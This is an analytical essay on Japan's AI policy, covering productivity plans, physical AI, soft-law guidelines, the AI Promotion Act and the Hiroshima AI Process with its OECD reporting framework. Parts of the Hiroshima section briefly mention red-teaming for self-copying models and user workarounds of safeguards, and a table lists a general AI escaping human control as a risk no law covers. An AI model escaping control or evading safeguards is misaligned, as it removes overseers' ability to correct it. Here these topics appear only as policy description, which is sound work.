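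One weakness in this plan is that most of the available AI is foreign. Japan pays other countries more for cloud computing, software, online advertising and similar services than it earns from selling them abroad. This digital deficit was 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, up from about 5.5 trillion the year before and larger than the country's record tourism surplus. If Japanese companies use far more AI, as the government asks, the deficit will probably grow before any domestic product can reduce it.

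A company that pays an American provider can still be better off if it becomes much more productive, whatever happens to the trade balance. The stronger worry is dependence, since a foreign supplier can raise its prices or cut off access. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office called its answer open "AI Sovereignty", which means avoiding too much reliance on any one country or company while making Japan a supplier of chips, materials and equipment that others cannot do without.

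The government has also estimated how much AI might help. In June 2026 two of its economic councils projected that faster adoption would raise the growth of total factor productivity, meaning the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 0.2 percentage points. Economists often break growth down roughly like this:

growth in output ≈ growth in productivity + 0.6 × growth in labour + 0.4 × growth in capital

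Between 1995 and 2024 Japan's working-age population shrank by about 0.56 per cent a year. If the number of workers fell at the same rate, growth would be about 0.34 points a year lower (0.6 × 0.56). On the government's figures, AI would make up for a little under three-fifths of that loss. So far the number of people in work has not fallen, because more women and older people have taken jobs, but the number who can still do so is limited. The projection for AI could be too low, given rapid progress since 2025, or too high, given Japan's slow adoption.

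### Physical AI

The second plan concentrates on two kinds of AI in which the cabinet thinks Japan can still win. "Vertical" AI is built for one industry and trained on that industry's data, including the know-how of experienced workers. "Physical" AI perceives the real world and acts in it through a machine, such as a self-driving car or a robot that can handle unfamiliar objects.

The reasoning is that American companies trained their models largely on text from the internet, where Japan had no advantage. Japanese companies have a lot of data that is not on the internet, such as records of how a skilled shipbuilder welds or how a factory keeps its machines running. They also make robots and their parts. This is a more concrete argument for robots than the Inobe family was, and it does not rely on Buddhism or comics.

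Ministries agreed an AI Robotics Strategy in March 2026, and the July plan builds on it. The state will support a Japanese foundation model for robots, a large general model that makers can adapt to many machines and tasks. It will also support domestic robot makers and suppliers of motors, speed reducers, sensors and batteries, as well as the first customers. At a meeting organised by the Cabinet Office on 10 July, Takaichi told the industry minister to speed up investment in mass production and the creation of a world centre for AI robotics. Like the leasing scheme of 1980, the plan supports both makers and buyers, but on a far larger scale. The government appears to project public and private investment by fiscal 2040 of 10.5 trillion yen in physical AI, 23.1 trillion in vertical AI and 68 trillion in semiconductors, though the English translation is unclear about which figure belongs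 to which sector.

One reason for doubt is that China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so its factories are producing more of the same kind of data. Japan's earlier experience with care robots also suggests that a machine can work well in a demonstration and still need a member of staff beside it. Robots that learn may overcome this problem, which arose partly because earlier machines could only do what they were programmed to do. The case for physical AI as a remedy for labour shortages depends on their doing so, but the July plan offers little evidence that they will.

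### Clearing laws out of the way

The government has turned the deregulation promised in the Fifth Plan and the 2019 principles into a programme. From 2022 it reviewed about 10,000 legal provisions that required visual inspection, attendance in person or paper records, so that ministries could allow digital methods instead. In the first AI Basic Plan, the cabinet promised a similar review of rules that obstruct AI. The second plan made this review a task for the whole government, coordinated by a new team in the Cabinet Secretariat, and ministries were carrying it out in autumn 2026.

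Japanese companies normally need a person's consent before they pass that person's data to someone else. Under a 2026 amendment to the privacy law, they no longer need it if the recipient will use the data only to develop AI or for other work that amounts to compiling statistics. The reasoning is that a model trained on millions of records learns patterns that don't depend on any one individual. Because someone could use the data for another purpose, the amendment also introduced penalties for breaking the conditions.

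Making the law friendlier to AI does not always mean fewer penalties. In its July plan, the cabinet ordered a review of obstructive rules. It also ordered a review of the AI Promotion Act because of dangerous new models, and that review led to the November proposal for penalties.

### A slogan for an engineering problem?

Society 5.0 can be criticised as only a slogan. The label covered everything from tractors to hotel services, so almost any ministry could attach it to an existing project, and nobody set a test for whether Japan had achieved it. The government's admission about digitalisation in 2021 supports this criticism, as does how easily it dropped the name. In its defence, a shared phrase can get divided ministries and companies to work on common standards, which was the purpose of the common platform. However, Japan did not get the result it wanted, and its low use of AI in 2025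 is hard to reconcile with a decade of successful coordination.

Another complaint is that the planners started from technology and then looked for uses. They could reply that they chose the 11 systems because of economic and social problems, but the plan has far more detail on connecting the systems than on what an isolated old person in a village, for example, wants from them. Many people who do not use generative AI say they do not need it, as one would expect if the technology had come before the demand.

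The most serious objection is that officials treat ageing as an engineering problem. Japan has too few care workers partly because care work pays badly, and too few children partly because women expect to do most of the work of raising them. Robots change neither the pay nor the expectation. Robertson makes this argument about the family, and Wright's months in a care home support it for nursing.

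A child born in 2026 will not start work until the 2040s, so even a sudden rise in births would leave Japan short of workers for about two decades, and any government would look for ways to get more done with fewer people. Japanese employers have also hired many more foreign workers, although the government's picture of the Inobes' home had robots in place of foreigners. The health ministry counted about 900,000 foreign workers in 2015, just before the cabinet adopted Society 5.0, and 2.3 million in 2024.

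## How guidelines without penalties work

While removing laws that obstructed AI, the Japanese government also had to address the harm AI might cause. From 2021 it published goals, let companies work out how to meet them, and left punishment to existing laws. Because the guidelines have no penalties, their effect depends on courts, customers, ministries that give out funding, and companies' wish to stay on good terms with officials.

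### Agile governance

METI set out the theory in a series of reports called *Governance Innovation*, which began in 2020. A law that prescribes conduct in detail assumes that its drafters know what the technology will look like when the law takes effect. With AI they usually don't, because legislation takes years and a system that learns from data can change after its release. In the second report, from 2021, METI's experts proposed that companies, officials and users should keep going round a cycle:

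1. They study the situation and its risks.
2. They set goals, such as treating loan applicants fairly.
3. They design a system for meeting the goals, which may include rules, software and contracts.
4. They run the system and explain it to the people it affects.
5. They evaluate the results and correct faults.
6. They check whether the goals still suit the situation, and begin again.

METI called this agile governance, after a style of software development in which programmers release early versions and revise them often. For example, a conventional rule might forbid a bank that uses AI to assess loans from considering an applicant's address. Under agile governance, the bank would choose a measure of fairness, such as the gap in approval rates between men and women with similar incomes. It would test the system against this measure every month and retrain it when the gap grew. If customers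 showed that the measure missed another kind of unfairness, the bank would replace the measure.

In this example the bank evaluates its own work. It can choose an easy measure, and it has little reason to publish a bad result. The cycle only works if somebody outside the bank knows enough to object, and METI's experts mostly relied on voluntary disclosure to inform outsiders.

In July 2021 another METI expert group applied the approach to AI in *AI Governance in Japan*. The group concluded that binding rules covering AI in every sector were unnecessary for the time being. It recommended non-binding guidance, with legislation only in particular fields.

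### The AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024, METI and MIC merged their separate earlier AI guidelines into the *AI Business Operator Guidelines*, also known in English as the AI Guidelines for Business. They revised the document in November 2024 and March 2025.

The ministries address three kinds of business. Developers build and train models, providers put AI into a product or service, and business users use it in their work. The education company Benesse, for example, is a provider. According to the expert group's interim report of February 2025, it offers children AI developed by other firms as a helper for their school research projects.

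The guidelines leave out people who use AI privately and people whose work becomes training data. The expert group categorized the parties in the same way. NAFCA, a federation of people who work in anime, objected that generative AI cannot exist without training data. In the Cabinet Office's summary of public comments, officials replied that the report mentioned data suppliers, but did not count them among the main parties.

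The ministries ask each company to work on the first seven of the ten principles: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. They ask companies to pursue the other three, education, fair competition and innovation, together with the rest of society. Each kind of business also has its own list. Developers should check their training data for bias, providers should tell customers what a system cannot do, and users should keep to the purposes the provider intended. The ministries also ask developers of the most advanced systems to follow the principles and code of the Hiroshima AI Process.

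No company has to register, file a report or obtain a certificate. The ministries supply checklists and worksheets, which a company can fill in and keep. A company that wants to show outsiders that it complies can publish its own AI policy, give the checklist to a customer, or seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In practice, companies usually show compliance to their business partners rather than to the state.

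This makes it hard to tell how many firms comply. The expert group cited a 2023 survey by the consultancy PwC in which fewer Japanese than American companies were taking steps to manage the risks of AI. The survey predates the guidelines, but it doesn't support the idea that Japanese firms would have taken such steps without being asked.

Voluntary rules also have drawbacks. The Japan Association of New Economy, which represents technology companies, told officials that small start-ups lacked the staff to work out how to follow the guidelines. It also said that uncertainty about which uses of AI were improper discouraged companies from trying new ones.

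### The AI Promotion Act

The AI Promotion Act of 2025 gave this system a statutory basis without making the guidelines binding. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, classes it as a "fundamental law", the Japanese term for a statute that sets out principles and the direction of policy and leaves the details to others. The Act aims to raise living standards and help the economy by promoting AI research and use.

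In January 2025 the Cabinet Office explained its draft bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to the cabinet. The Cabinet Office's notes show that officials modelled the bill on a 2014 law for promoting medical research and printed the two texts side by side. A law that coordinates research has little need for inspectors or fines, so using this model left penalties out from the start.

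The officials did make one clause firmer than the original. The 2014 law requires companies to try to cooperate with government measures, while Article 7 of the AI bill requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate. Neither duty carries a penalty. Research bodies and citizens still need only try under the bill. The reason given in the notes for the firmer duty is that companies have a role in carrying AI from research into society. FPF translates the companies' duty as "endeavor to cooperate", which is weaker than the bill's wording.

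Three other provisions matter for how the system works:

- Article 13 tells the state to prepare guidelines that follow the spirit of international norms.
- Article 16 tells the state to gather information on AI, to analyse cases in which improper development or use harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice on the basis of what it finds.
- A supplementary clause tells the government to review how the law is working and to act if necessary. The Cabinet Office wrote that this was meant for risks that had not yet appeared, and the clause left room for the penalties that the government proposed in 2026.

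Article 16 is the nearest thing in the Act to a power over companies. In its interim report, the expert group had argued that the state needed a statute to obtain information from Japanese and foreign companies, because without that information it could not investigate serious accidents or inform the public. The Act only partly meets this need. Officials can request information and companies have a duty to provide it, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

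### Laws that already bind companies

When critics called the guidelines weak, the expert group mainly replied that many laws already applied to AI. It listed the risks and the laws that covered them. The table gives a selection.

| What could go wrong | Main existing laws |
| --- | --- |
| A self-driving car malfunctions | Road Transport Vehicle Act, Product Liability Act, Civil Code |
| A developer trains a model on personal data without consent | Personal information law |
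| A model produces pictures much like a known cartoon character | Copyright Act |
| Someone spreads fake sexual images or imitates a voice to commit fraud | Criminal Code, Civil Code |
| Someone writes a computer virus with AI | Criminal Code, law on unauthorised access |
| A company makes unfair hiring decisions with AI | Labour, disability and personal information laws |
| A person absorbed in conversations with an AI commits suicide | Basic Act on Suicide Prevention |
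| A general AI escapes human control | None |

Some of these laws were already in use. The group described criminal cases over pornographic videos altered to show celebrities' faces, a computer virus written with generative AI, and a fraud that relied on a fictitious woman.

Some sectors also have rules that apply before any harm occurs. In a May 2024 paper surveying Japan's rules, the AI strategy team noted that the health minister must approve high-risk medical devices that use AI, and that the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. Credit card companies may use AI to estimate what a customer can afford, but not in a way that could lead to unfair discrimination.

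The list includes some laws that apply only loosely. The suicide prevention law, for example, requires public bodies to make policy but gives a bereaved family no claim against the maker of a chatbot. The draft table listed "none" for that risk, and officials added the law after a member of the public suggested it. JEITA, the electronics industry association, had instead responded to the draft by advising the government to focus any new legislation on the two risks that no law covered.

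### Article 30-4: a statute that enables AI

Japanese officials were willing to use statutes to help AI developers. In 2018 the Diet amended the Copyright Act, and the new Article 30-4 took effect in January 2019. It allows anyone, including a for-profit company, to copy a protected work without permission or payment, as far as necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

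The reasoning was that copyright protects a work as something people read, watch or listen to, and a computer that extracts statistical patterns from a million novels is not using them in that way. This was easier to accept when the patterns went into translation software or search engines, but since 2022 generative AI has been able to produce new pictures and stories that compete with the originals.

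In March 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs published a non-binding interpretation of the article. The agency explained that the exception does not cover training meant to reproduce the expression of particular works, such as building a model to generate pictures of one cartoon character. The official explanation of the limits on this statutory permission is therefore only a guideline. Many commenters on the interim report objected to this arrangement and asked for a legal duty to disclose training data.

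A guideline could not have replaced Article 30-4, because developers needed a rule that would hold up in court, and a ministry's opinion does not bind copyright owners or courts. People harmed by AI need the same kind of certainty, and the government mostly relied on general laws written before modern AI to protect them.

### Why companies follow advice they could ignore

Administrative guidance, which MITI used to bring robot makers into the leasing company, worked in the past partly because ministries controlled things that companies needed. In 1965 MITI asked steelmakers to cut production during a recession, and Sumitomo Metal Industries refused to cut as much as MITI wanted. Sumitomo gave way after MITI threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal.

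Such threats are now harder to make. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that officials could not keep withholding a building permit to enforce their guidance once the builder had clearly refused to follow it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 forbids officials to treat anyone badly for declining guidance. Legally, guidance is a request to a particular person or company. The AI guidelines address everybody, so they become guidance in this sense only when an official uses them to tell one company what to change. Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act gives officials a basis for doing that.

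Ministries can lawfully press companies to follow guidelines by making compliance a condition of subsidies. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes how this works in farming, where the agriculture ministry has published guidelines on contracts for AI and data to protect farmers' know-how when equipment collects data about their fields. When a farmer or cooperative buys smart farming equipment with a subsidy, the service contract has to follow the guidelines. A supplier that wants subsidised customers must therefore accept the terms, and a farmer can sue if the supplier breaches the signed contract. Baker McKenzie's lawyers mention the term "semi-hard law" for rules of this kind.

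Government purchasing can have a similar effect. In February 2025 Japan had no guidelines specifically for buying AI, and the expert group recommended some, partly because private buyers might copy them. The Digital Agency published guidelines on generative AI for government bodies that May.

Courts can turn voluntary guidance into a standard of care. A person who sues for negligence under the Civil Code must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions, and judges often consult professional guidance to decide what was reasonable. In the clearest example, a boy suffered brain damage during an operation under spinal anaesthesia. The leaflet supplied with the anaesthetic advised checking blood pressure every two minutes, but the doctors followed the common practice of checking every five. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a doctor who departs from such a leaflet without a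 good reason is presumed negligent, even if other doctors do the same.

A court could treat the AI guidelines in the same way, which is why Habuka said that following them may lower a company's legal risk. But a request to consider fairness is less precise than an instruction to measure every two minutes, so it leaves a defendant more room to argue. The checklists may count for more in court than the principles, because whether a company carried out a check is a yes-or-no question.

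Reputation is the mechanism foreign observers mention most. According to FPF, Japanese media reported that the government would probably be able to publish the names of companies behind serious violations. The bill does not explicitly grant this power, though Article 16 allows "other necessary measures". FPF argues that brand damage could strongly deter Japanese companies. This seems right for a bank or a carmaker, but less so for a small supplier unknown to the public or a foreign developer without a Japanese office.

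Companies also help to write the rules. Five of the 14 members of the expert group came from companies or industry bodies, including Fujitsu, NTT and Keidanren, and one was a consumer adviser. Nine of the 15 parties the group heard were companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Firms that took part know what officials expect and would find it awkward to reject the result. They can also keep the requirements light. The strategy team acknowledged that the industry might capture its regulators, since AI is so opaque to outsiders. Its remedy was to involve more private-sector experts in enforcement.

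### A hiring tool that discriminates

Suppose a company screens video interviews with an AI system it bought from a supplier. The system learned from the company's past recruits, who were mostly men, and gives women lower scores. A rejected applicant finds out and complains.

Under the AI guidelines, both the supplier and the company have fallen short on fairness, but this has no legal consequence in itself. Under the AI Promotion Act, the government could investigate the case and advise the company to correct or withdraw the tool. If the company ignored the advice, its main worry would be publicity.

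The Equal Employment Opportunity Act goes further and bans sex discrimination in recruitment. The labour ministry can demand a report, recommend changes and publish the company's name if it ignores the recommendation. The ministry first published a name in 2015, that of a clinic that had dismissed a pregnant employee. The Act allows a fine of up to 200,000 yen, but only for failing to report or reporting falsely.

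The law is weaker if the tool ignores sex but marks down career gaps, which women have more often. Japanese law bans indirect discrimination only for a short list of practices, such as unnecessary height requirements or insisting that recruits be willing to move anywhere in the country, and marking down career gaps is not on the list. Applicants also have less protection on other grounds. The strategy team cited the Labour Standards Act as a ban on discrimination by nationality or creed, but in 1973 the Supreme Court held that this provision covers working conditions after hiring, not the decision to hire.

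The personal information law would apply if the company had used applicants' data for a purpose it had not disclosed. The Personal Information Protection Commission can recommend changes and then order them, and a company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to 100 million yen. This is the largest possible penalty in the case, but the law covers how companies handle data, so a company could comply with it and still discriminate.

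The applicant could also sue for damages. She would have to show that the tool treated her worse because she was a woman, and the company and its supplier would hold the evidence. If she won, she could expect modest compensation, since Japanese courts do not award punitive damages.

A real case followed much the same path. In 2019 it emerged that Recruit Career, which ran a job site for students called Rikunabi, had sold employers scores predicting how likely each student was to turn down a job offer. It had calculated the scores from students' browsing, in many cases without proper consent. The privacy commission issued its first formal recommendation to any company, the labour authorities gave guidance, and employers that had bought the scores received guidance too. Nobody paid a fine, but the company abandoned the service amid heavy criticism, and the Diet tightened the privacy law the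 next year. Soft measures stopped the practice quickly once it was public, but the company was a famous Japanese brand that depended on students' trust.

The strategy team saw no need for a new law on hiring, because a person made the final check on every applicant whom the AI had rejected. But a reviewer who sees a low score first may simply agree with it. A year later, the expert group was a little more worried and advised the government to find out how companies were screening job seekers with AI. In the EU, hiring systems count as high-risk, and suppliers will have to assess them before putting them on the market.

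### The binding rules Japan considered

In early 2024 Japan came close to adopting binding rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. That February, four lawyers and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, presented a draft outline of a "Basic Act for the Promotion of Responsible AI". They were members of a working group under the Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team. They argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules for these models and that Japan would suffer without them.

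They described two ways this could happen. A company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process might offer a frontier model in Japan, and the government would know nothing about the model's training data or security. Or a Western company might share information with Japan voluntarily in normal times, but after an accident it would deal first with the American and European authorities that could punish it, and Japan would learn about the problem late.

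The second scenario shows a weakness in voluntary cooperation, which is that a foreign developer short of time will respond to a regulator that can fine it before one that can only make requests. This weakness doesn't depend on the goodwill of Japanese firms.

| | Draft of February 2024 | AI Promotion Act of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies covered | Developers of large foundation models, designated by the state | All companies that use AI in business |
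| Main duty | Set up seven kinds of safeguard | Cooperate with government measures |
| Reporting | Regular reports to the state or a body such as Japan AISI | Information on request |
| After a breach or accident | Compulsory reports and on-site inspections | Investigation, guidance and advice |
| Sanctions | Surcharges and criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None |

The seven safeguards included internal and external safety tests in high-risk areas, protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), sharing information about risks with governments, and publishing what a model can and cannot do. The lawyers took them almost unchanged from promises large American AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The statute would have described the safeguards in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would have written the detailed standards. This approach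 was based on a Japanese law under which large online platforms report to METI on how they treat the businesses that sell through them.

In April the Liberal Democratic Party adopted the idea in its AI white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024). The project team had heard from more than 80 experts, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It wanted guidelines to remain the basis of Japanese policy, but called for a minimal legal framework for models that pose extremely large risks. In the white paper's subtitle, the team called for Japan to become the world's most AI-friendly country. It evidently saw no conflict between this goal and binding rules, which it thought would make people readier to use AI.

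Three of the five people behind the February draft, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada and Professor Ikegai, then sat on the bodies that produced the interim report. The officials and experts who chose the lighter approach therefore had a detailed alternative to consider.

### The reasons officials gave

In May 2024 the strategy team gave three reasons for Japan's reliance on soft law: the country needed AI to make up for its shrinking workforce, legislation lagged behind the technology, and detailed rules could hold back innovation. It left open whether large models needed binding rules. It noted that such rules could make people more confident about using AI, but would also be costly for companies and difficult to enforce on developers abroad who ignored them. It also doubted that officials could identify dangerous models by their size, as the EU and the United States did, because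 smaller models were becoming more capable.

The expert group accepted that penalties make rules more effective and that soft law relies on companies' own efforts. But officials need time to define an offence clearly, and by then the technology may have changed. The group held that the state should legislate only where it could not expect companies to act by themselves. It also thought that a law without penalties would have some effect just by setting out companies' responsibilities.

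One of the expert group's arguments was that Japanese companies, which are generally thought to be careful about obeying the law, might hold back more than necessary from new research and services if the state introduced new rules. The legal-culture explanation relies on the same readiness to comply, but the group feared it would make companies too cautious.

JEITA objected that the habits of Japanese firms were a poor starting point, because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI that Japanese people use. It added that many foreign firms had higher ethical standards than Japanese ones. An individual commenter also doubted that Japanese firms were especially law-abiding.

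The argument about excessive caution is a reasonable objection to broad rules for every business, but it barely applies to the February draft, which would have covered a few developers of very large models, most of them foreign. To address the argument about speed, the draft left the details to standards that could change without a new law. The difficulty of choosing which models to cover does count against the draft. So does the difficulty of forcing foreign developers to obey, but that also counts against relying on voluntary cooperation.

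The Cabinet Office's notes of January 2025 mostly explain why Japan needed an AI law. Officials told the Cabinet Legislation Bureau that AI spreads from research to use quickly, needs expensive shared equipment and matters for national security, and that no existing law or headquarters covered all of this. The closest the notes come to discussing enforcement is a remark on Article 13 that international norms do not require countries to use compulsion, so guidelines without it are acceptable. The notes mention robots as an example of how AI could relieve the labour shortage in care homes.

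The notes also show that officials wanted safeguards because they thought reducing anxiety about AI would help it spread. They blamed Japan's low use of AI partly on fears about copyright and other risks. They cited a 2024 poll in which about 80 per cent of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious about its spread, while about 70 per cent of those who had not used it were more anxious than hopeful.

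In a survey of 17 countries by the consultancy KPMG, which the expert group cited, 77 per cent of Japanese respondents thought that AI needed regulation, which was about average. Only 13 per cent thought that existing laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any of the countries.

The government received 4,557 comments on the draft of the interim report, 4,217 of them from 1,868 individuals and the rest from 38 companies and organisations. Individuals, many of them worried about copyright and fake images, mainly asked for rules with penalties. Companies mostly asked for clear definitions, light reporting and consistency with other countries. People who send comments are not a representative sample of the public. Officials made some changes in response, such as asking developers to reduce harmful outputs, but they did not add penalties, which was the approach most of the companies preferred.

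## The Hiroshima AI Process

The Hiroshima AI Process extends the method of Japan's business guidelines to other countries. Japanese officials had been working towards something like it since 2016.

### From Takamatsu to the OECD and the G20

In April 2016, when few governments had any policy on AI, Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers in Takamatsu. Takaichi, then minister for internal affairs and communications, proposed eight principles for AI research: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The controllability principle, that people should be able to control an AI system, shows that Japanese officials had thought about loss of control early on.

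The ministers did not adopt the list, but they agreed to keep discussing the subject with help from the OECD. MIC's experts expanded the list into draft guidelines for international discussion in 2017, and the ministry supported an OECD conference on AI in Paris that autumn. In May 2019 the OECD governments adopted five principles of their own, covering inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability.

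A month later Japan chaired the G20, which includes China, India and Russia as well as the G7 countries. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba and adopted principles drawn from the OECD's text, which the leaders then approved in Osaka. According to MIC's *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a chapter of the ministry's annual white paper, this was the first time the G20 had agreed on AI principles reflecting a "human-centred" approach.

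Most of Takaichi's eight subjects reappear in the OECD principles. This is weak evidence of Japanese influence, because almost every list of AI principles from those years included transparency, safety and accountability. Japan's clearer contribution was to put AI on the G7's agenda and keep it there.

### The agreement of 2023

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. They told their ministers to discuss generative AI and report by the end of the year, and named intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use among the topics. On 30 October the leaders published eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems, with a code of conduct that explains how to apply them.

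In December the G7 combined these texts into the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which has four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects. The ministers also extended the principles from developers to everyone who works with advanced AI and added a twelfth on responsible use, which is why some writers count eleven principles and others twelve.

The table compares the code's eleven actions with the promises that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made to the White House three months earlier.

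| Action in the Hiroshima code | Closest promise to the White House, July 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release | Test models with internal and external red teams |
| 2. Look for weaknesses and misuse after release | Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses |
| 3. Publish what a system can and cannot do, and its proper uses | The same, in nearly the same words |
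| 4. Share information and report incidents | Share information about risks with companies and governments |
| 5. Adopt and publish policies for managing risk | None |
| 6. Invest in security, including against insiders | Protect unreleased model weights, including against insiders |
| 7. Help users to identify AI-generated content | Help users to identify AI-generated sound and pictures |
| 8. Give priority to research on risks | Give priority to research on risks to society |
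| 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges | Develop AI for society's greatest challenges |
| 10. Support international technical standards | None |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

### What a developer undertakes

A company declares that it will follow the code's actions, rather than signing the code as a state signs a treaty. Since 2025, it can also publish a report on how it follows them.

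The first action calls for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. A company's own staff and independent outsiders should try to make a new model cause harm, working in a secure environment and at several stages before release. The G7 listed the dangers to consider, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, control over physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and discrimination. The company should then correct the faults and document what it did. The G7 also declared that nobody should deploy a system that poses unacceptable risks to safety or human rights, but it left companies to decide when a risk is that serious.

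If users find a way around a model's safeguards after its release, the G7 says the company should have a channel through which outsiders can report the problem, and might pay a reward. The company should also record the incident, fix the weakness, and work towards sharing what it learned with other developers, governments and researchers. But the G7 did not name an authority to receive incident reports or set a deadline for them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accept deadlines counted in days.

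Content provenance is information about where a picture, recording or text came from. Where technically feasible, the company should attach this information to what its model produces or add a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. The information should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. The company should also try to offer a tool that lets anyone check whether its system made a particular item. A forger can avoid these measures by using a model from a company that has not adopted them, so their effectiveness depends on most developers adopting them.

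### The OECD questionnaire

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 decided to monitor how companies applied the code and asked the OECD to work out how. After a trial that summer, the OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025. Its 39 open questions, in seven sections, covered subjects such as risk evaluation, security, transparency and content provenance.

To report under the framework, an organisation in an eligible country answers every question and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work, then publishes the report in full. According to the questions and answers in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. The organisation should report again every year. If it fails to do so or acts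 contrary to its report, the OECD can remove it from the list of participants, which is the only sanction.

The first 19 reports appeared in spring 2025, seven of them from Japanese companies. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of 20 reports, the OECD found that large technology firms were more likely than others to assess risks to society as a whole. Few organisations apart from some large firms used watermarks or similar tools.

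Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), of the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Brookings Institution, were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. Nine reports came from Japan and seven from the United States, and they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, one concentrated on particular models and ten did both, which made the reports hard to compare.

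Many questions were about whether an organisation did something, and companies tended to answer that they did, without much detail. Most companies did not separate measures already in place from plans. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results that would show whether the programmes worked. Some developers of the largest models relied on links to documents they had already published, although they had the most resources to answer fully.

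The OECD launched a simpler version of the reporting framework in May 2026, under France's G7 presidency. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, and organisations answer according to whether they develop models, build applications or use AI. Thirty-one organisations reported between June and September, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), the first in a series on the results. A fuller analysis will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

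One new subject is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use them. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. Assessing the whole system matters because the same model can do far more damage with access to a company's payment system than in a chat window.

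The 31 organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. The OECD's definition of an advanced AI system is broad enough to cover almost any modern AI. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to report, but by late November fewer than half of them had done so. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral were among those that had not yet used the new version. Meta had not reported in either round.

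The reports also provide limited evidence on whether Japanese firms are unusually ready to follow official advice. Japan supplied the most reports in the first round, far out of proportion to its share of the world's advanced AI developers. In the second round, France supplied nine, having supplied none before, and Japan supplied seven. The change followed a launch in Paris at which many French firms made pledges. Firms in both countries seem to take part when their own government promotes the scheme.

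### The Friends Group

The code would have limited reach if only seven governments supported it. In May 2024 Prime Minister Kishida, whose constituency was in Hiroshima, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris. KrASIA (2024) reported that he promised to take the lead in writing international rules for generative AI. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the group had grown from 49 to 66 countries and regions, and an associated Partners' Community had 38 companies and organisations.

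MIC last published a full list of the Friends Group's members in October 2025, in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). The members were the European Union and 57 countries, including 31 in Europe, 11 in Asia, seven in the Americas and three in Africa. The United States, Britain, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates were on the list, but China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa were not. Peru and Switzerland were not listed either, but they took part in the group's Tokyo meeting in March 2026, and Brazil sent an observer.

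Members support the "spirit" of the process and accept no obligations. At the Tokyo meeting, which 34 of the 66 members attended, they announced an action plan of voluntary projects for the next year. MIC's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* lists among these projects workshops on the OECD questionnaire and a study of how it fits with national rules. The members of the study group are MIC, a Singaporean agency and the Korean school that had filed a report. Joining therefore requires almost nothing of a country, which helps to explain why so many have joined. The number of members is poor evidence that the code affects what their companies do.

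### Can a code that nobody enforces matter?

The main complaint about the process is that nobody checks the answers or penalises developers who don't respond. Careless developers can therefore ignore the questionnaire, and careful ones get little credit for honest answers if others can make the same claims without evidence. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but the companies objected. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire answered it in the first round.

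One defence of the reports is that they give companies a common format under different legal systems. A Canadian firm selling the same model in Tokyo, Paris and New York may face different questions from each government, but it can describe its testing once, and customers in all three places can read the description. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes an attempt by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, to measure the overlap between the new questionnaire and the EU's AI law and code of practice. The Centre found that 80 per cent of the questions concerned matters the EU rules also cover. Of these, 58 per cent matched the EU requirements at least partly, or a little under half of all the questions.

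This overlap makes reporting less work for a company that already complies with EU law, because it can reuse the same evidence. A report helps much less with complying with EU law. The OECD tells participants that a report does not count as compliance with any other set of rules, and a company cannot satisfy a European regulator with unverified answers.

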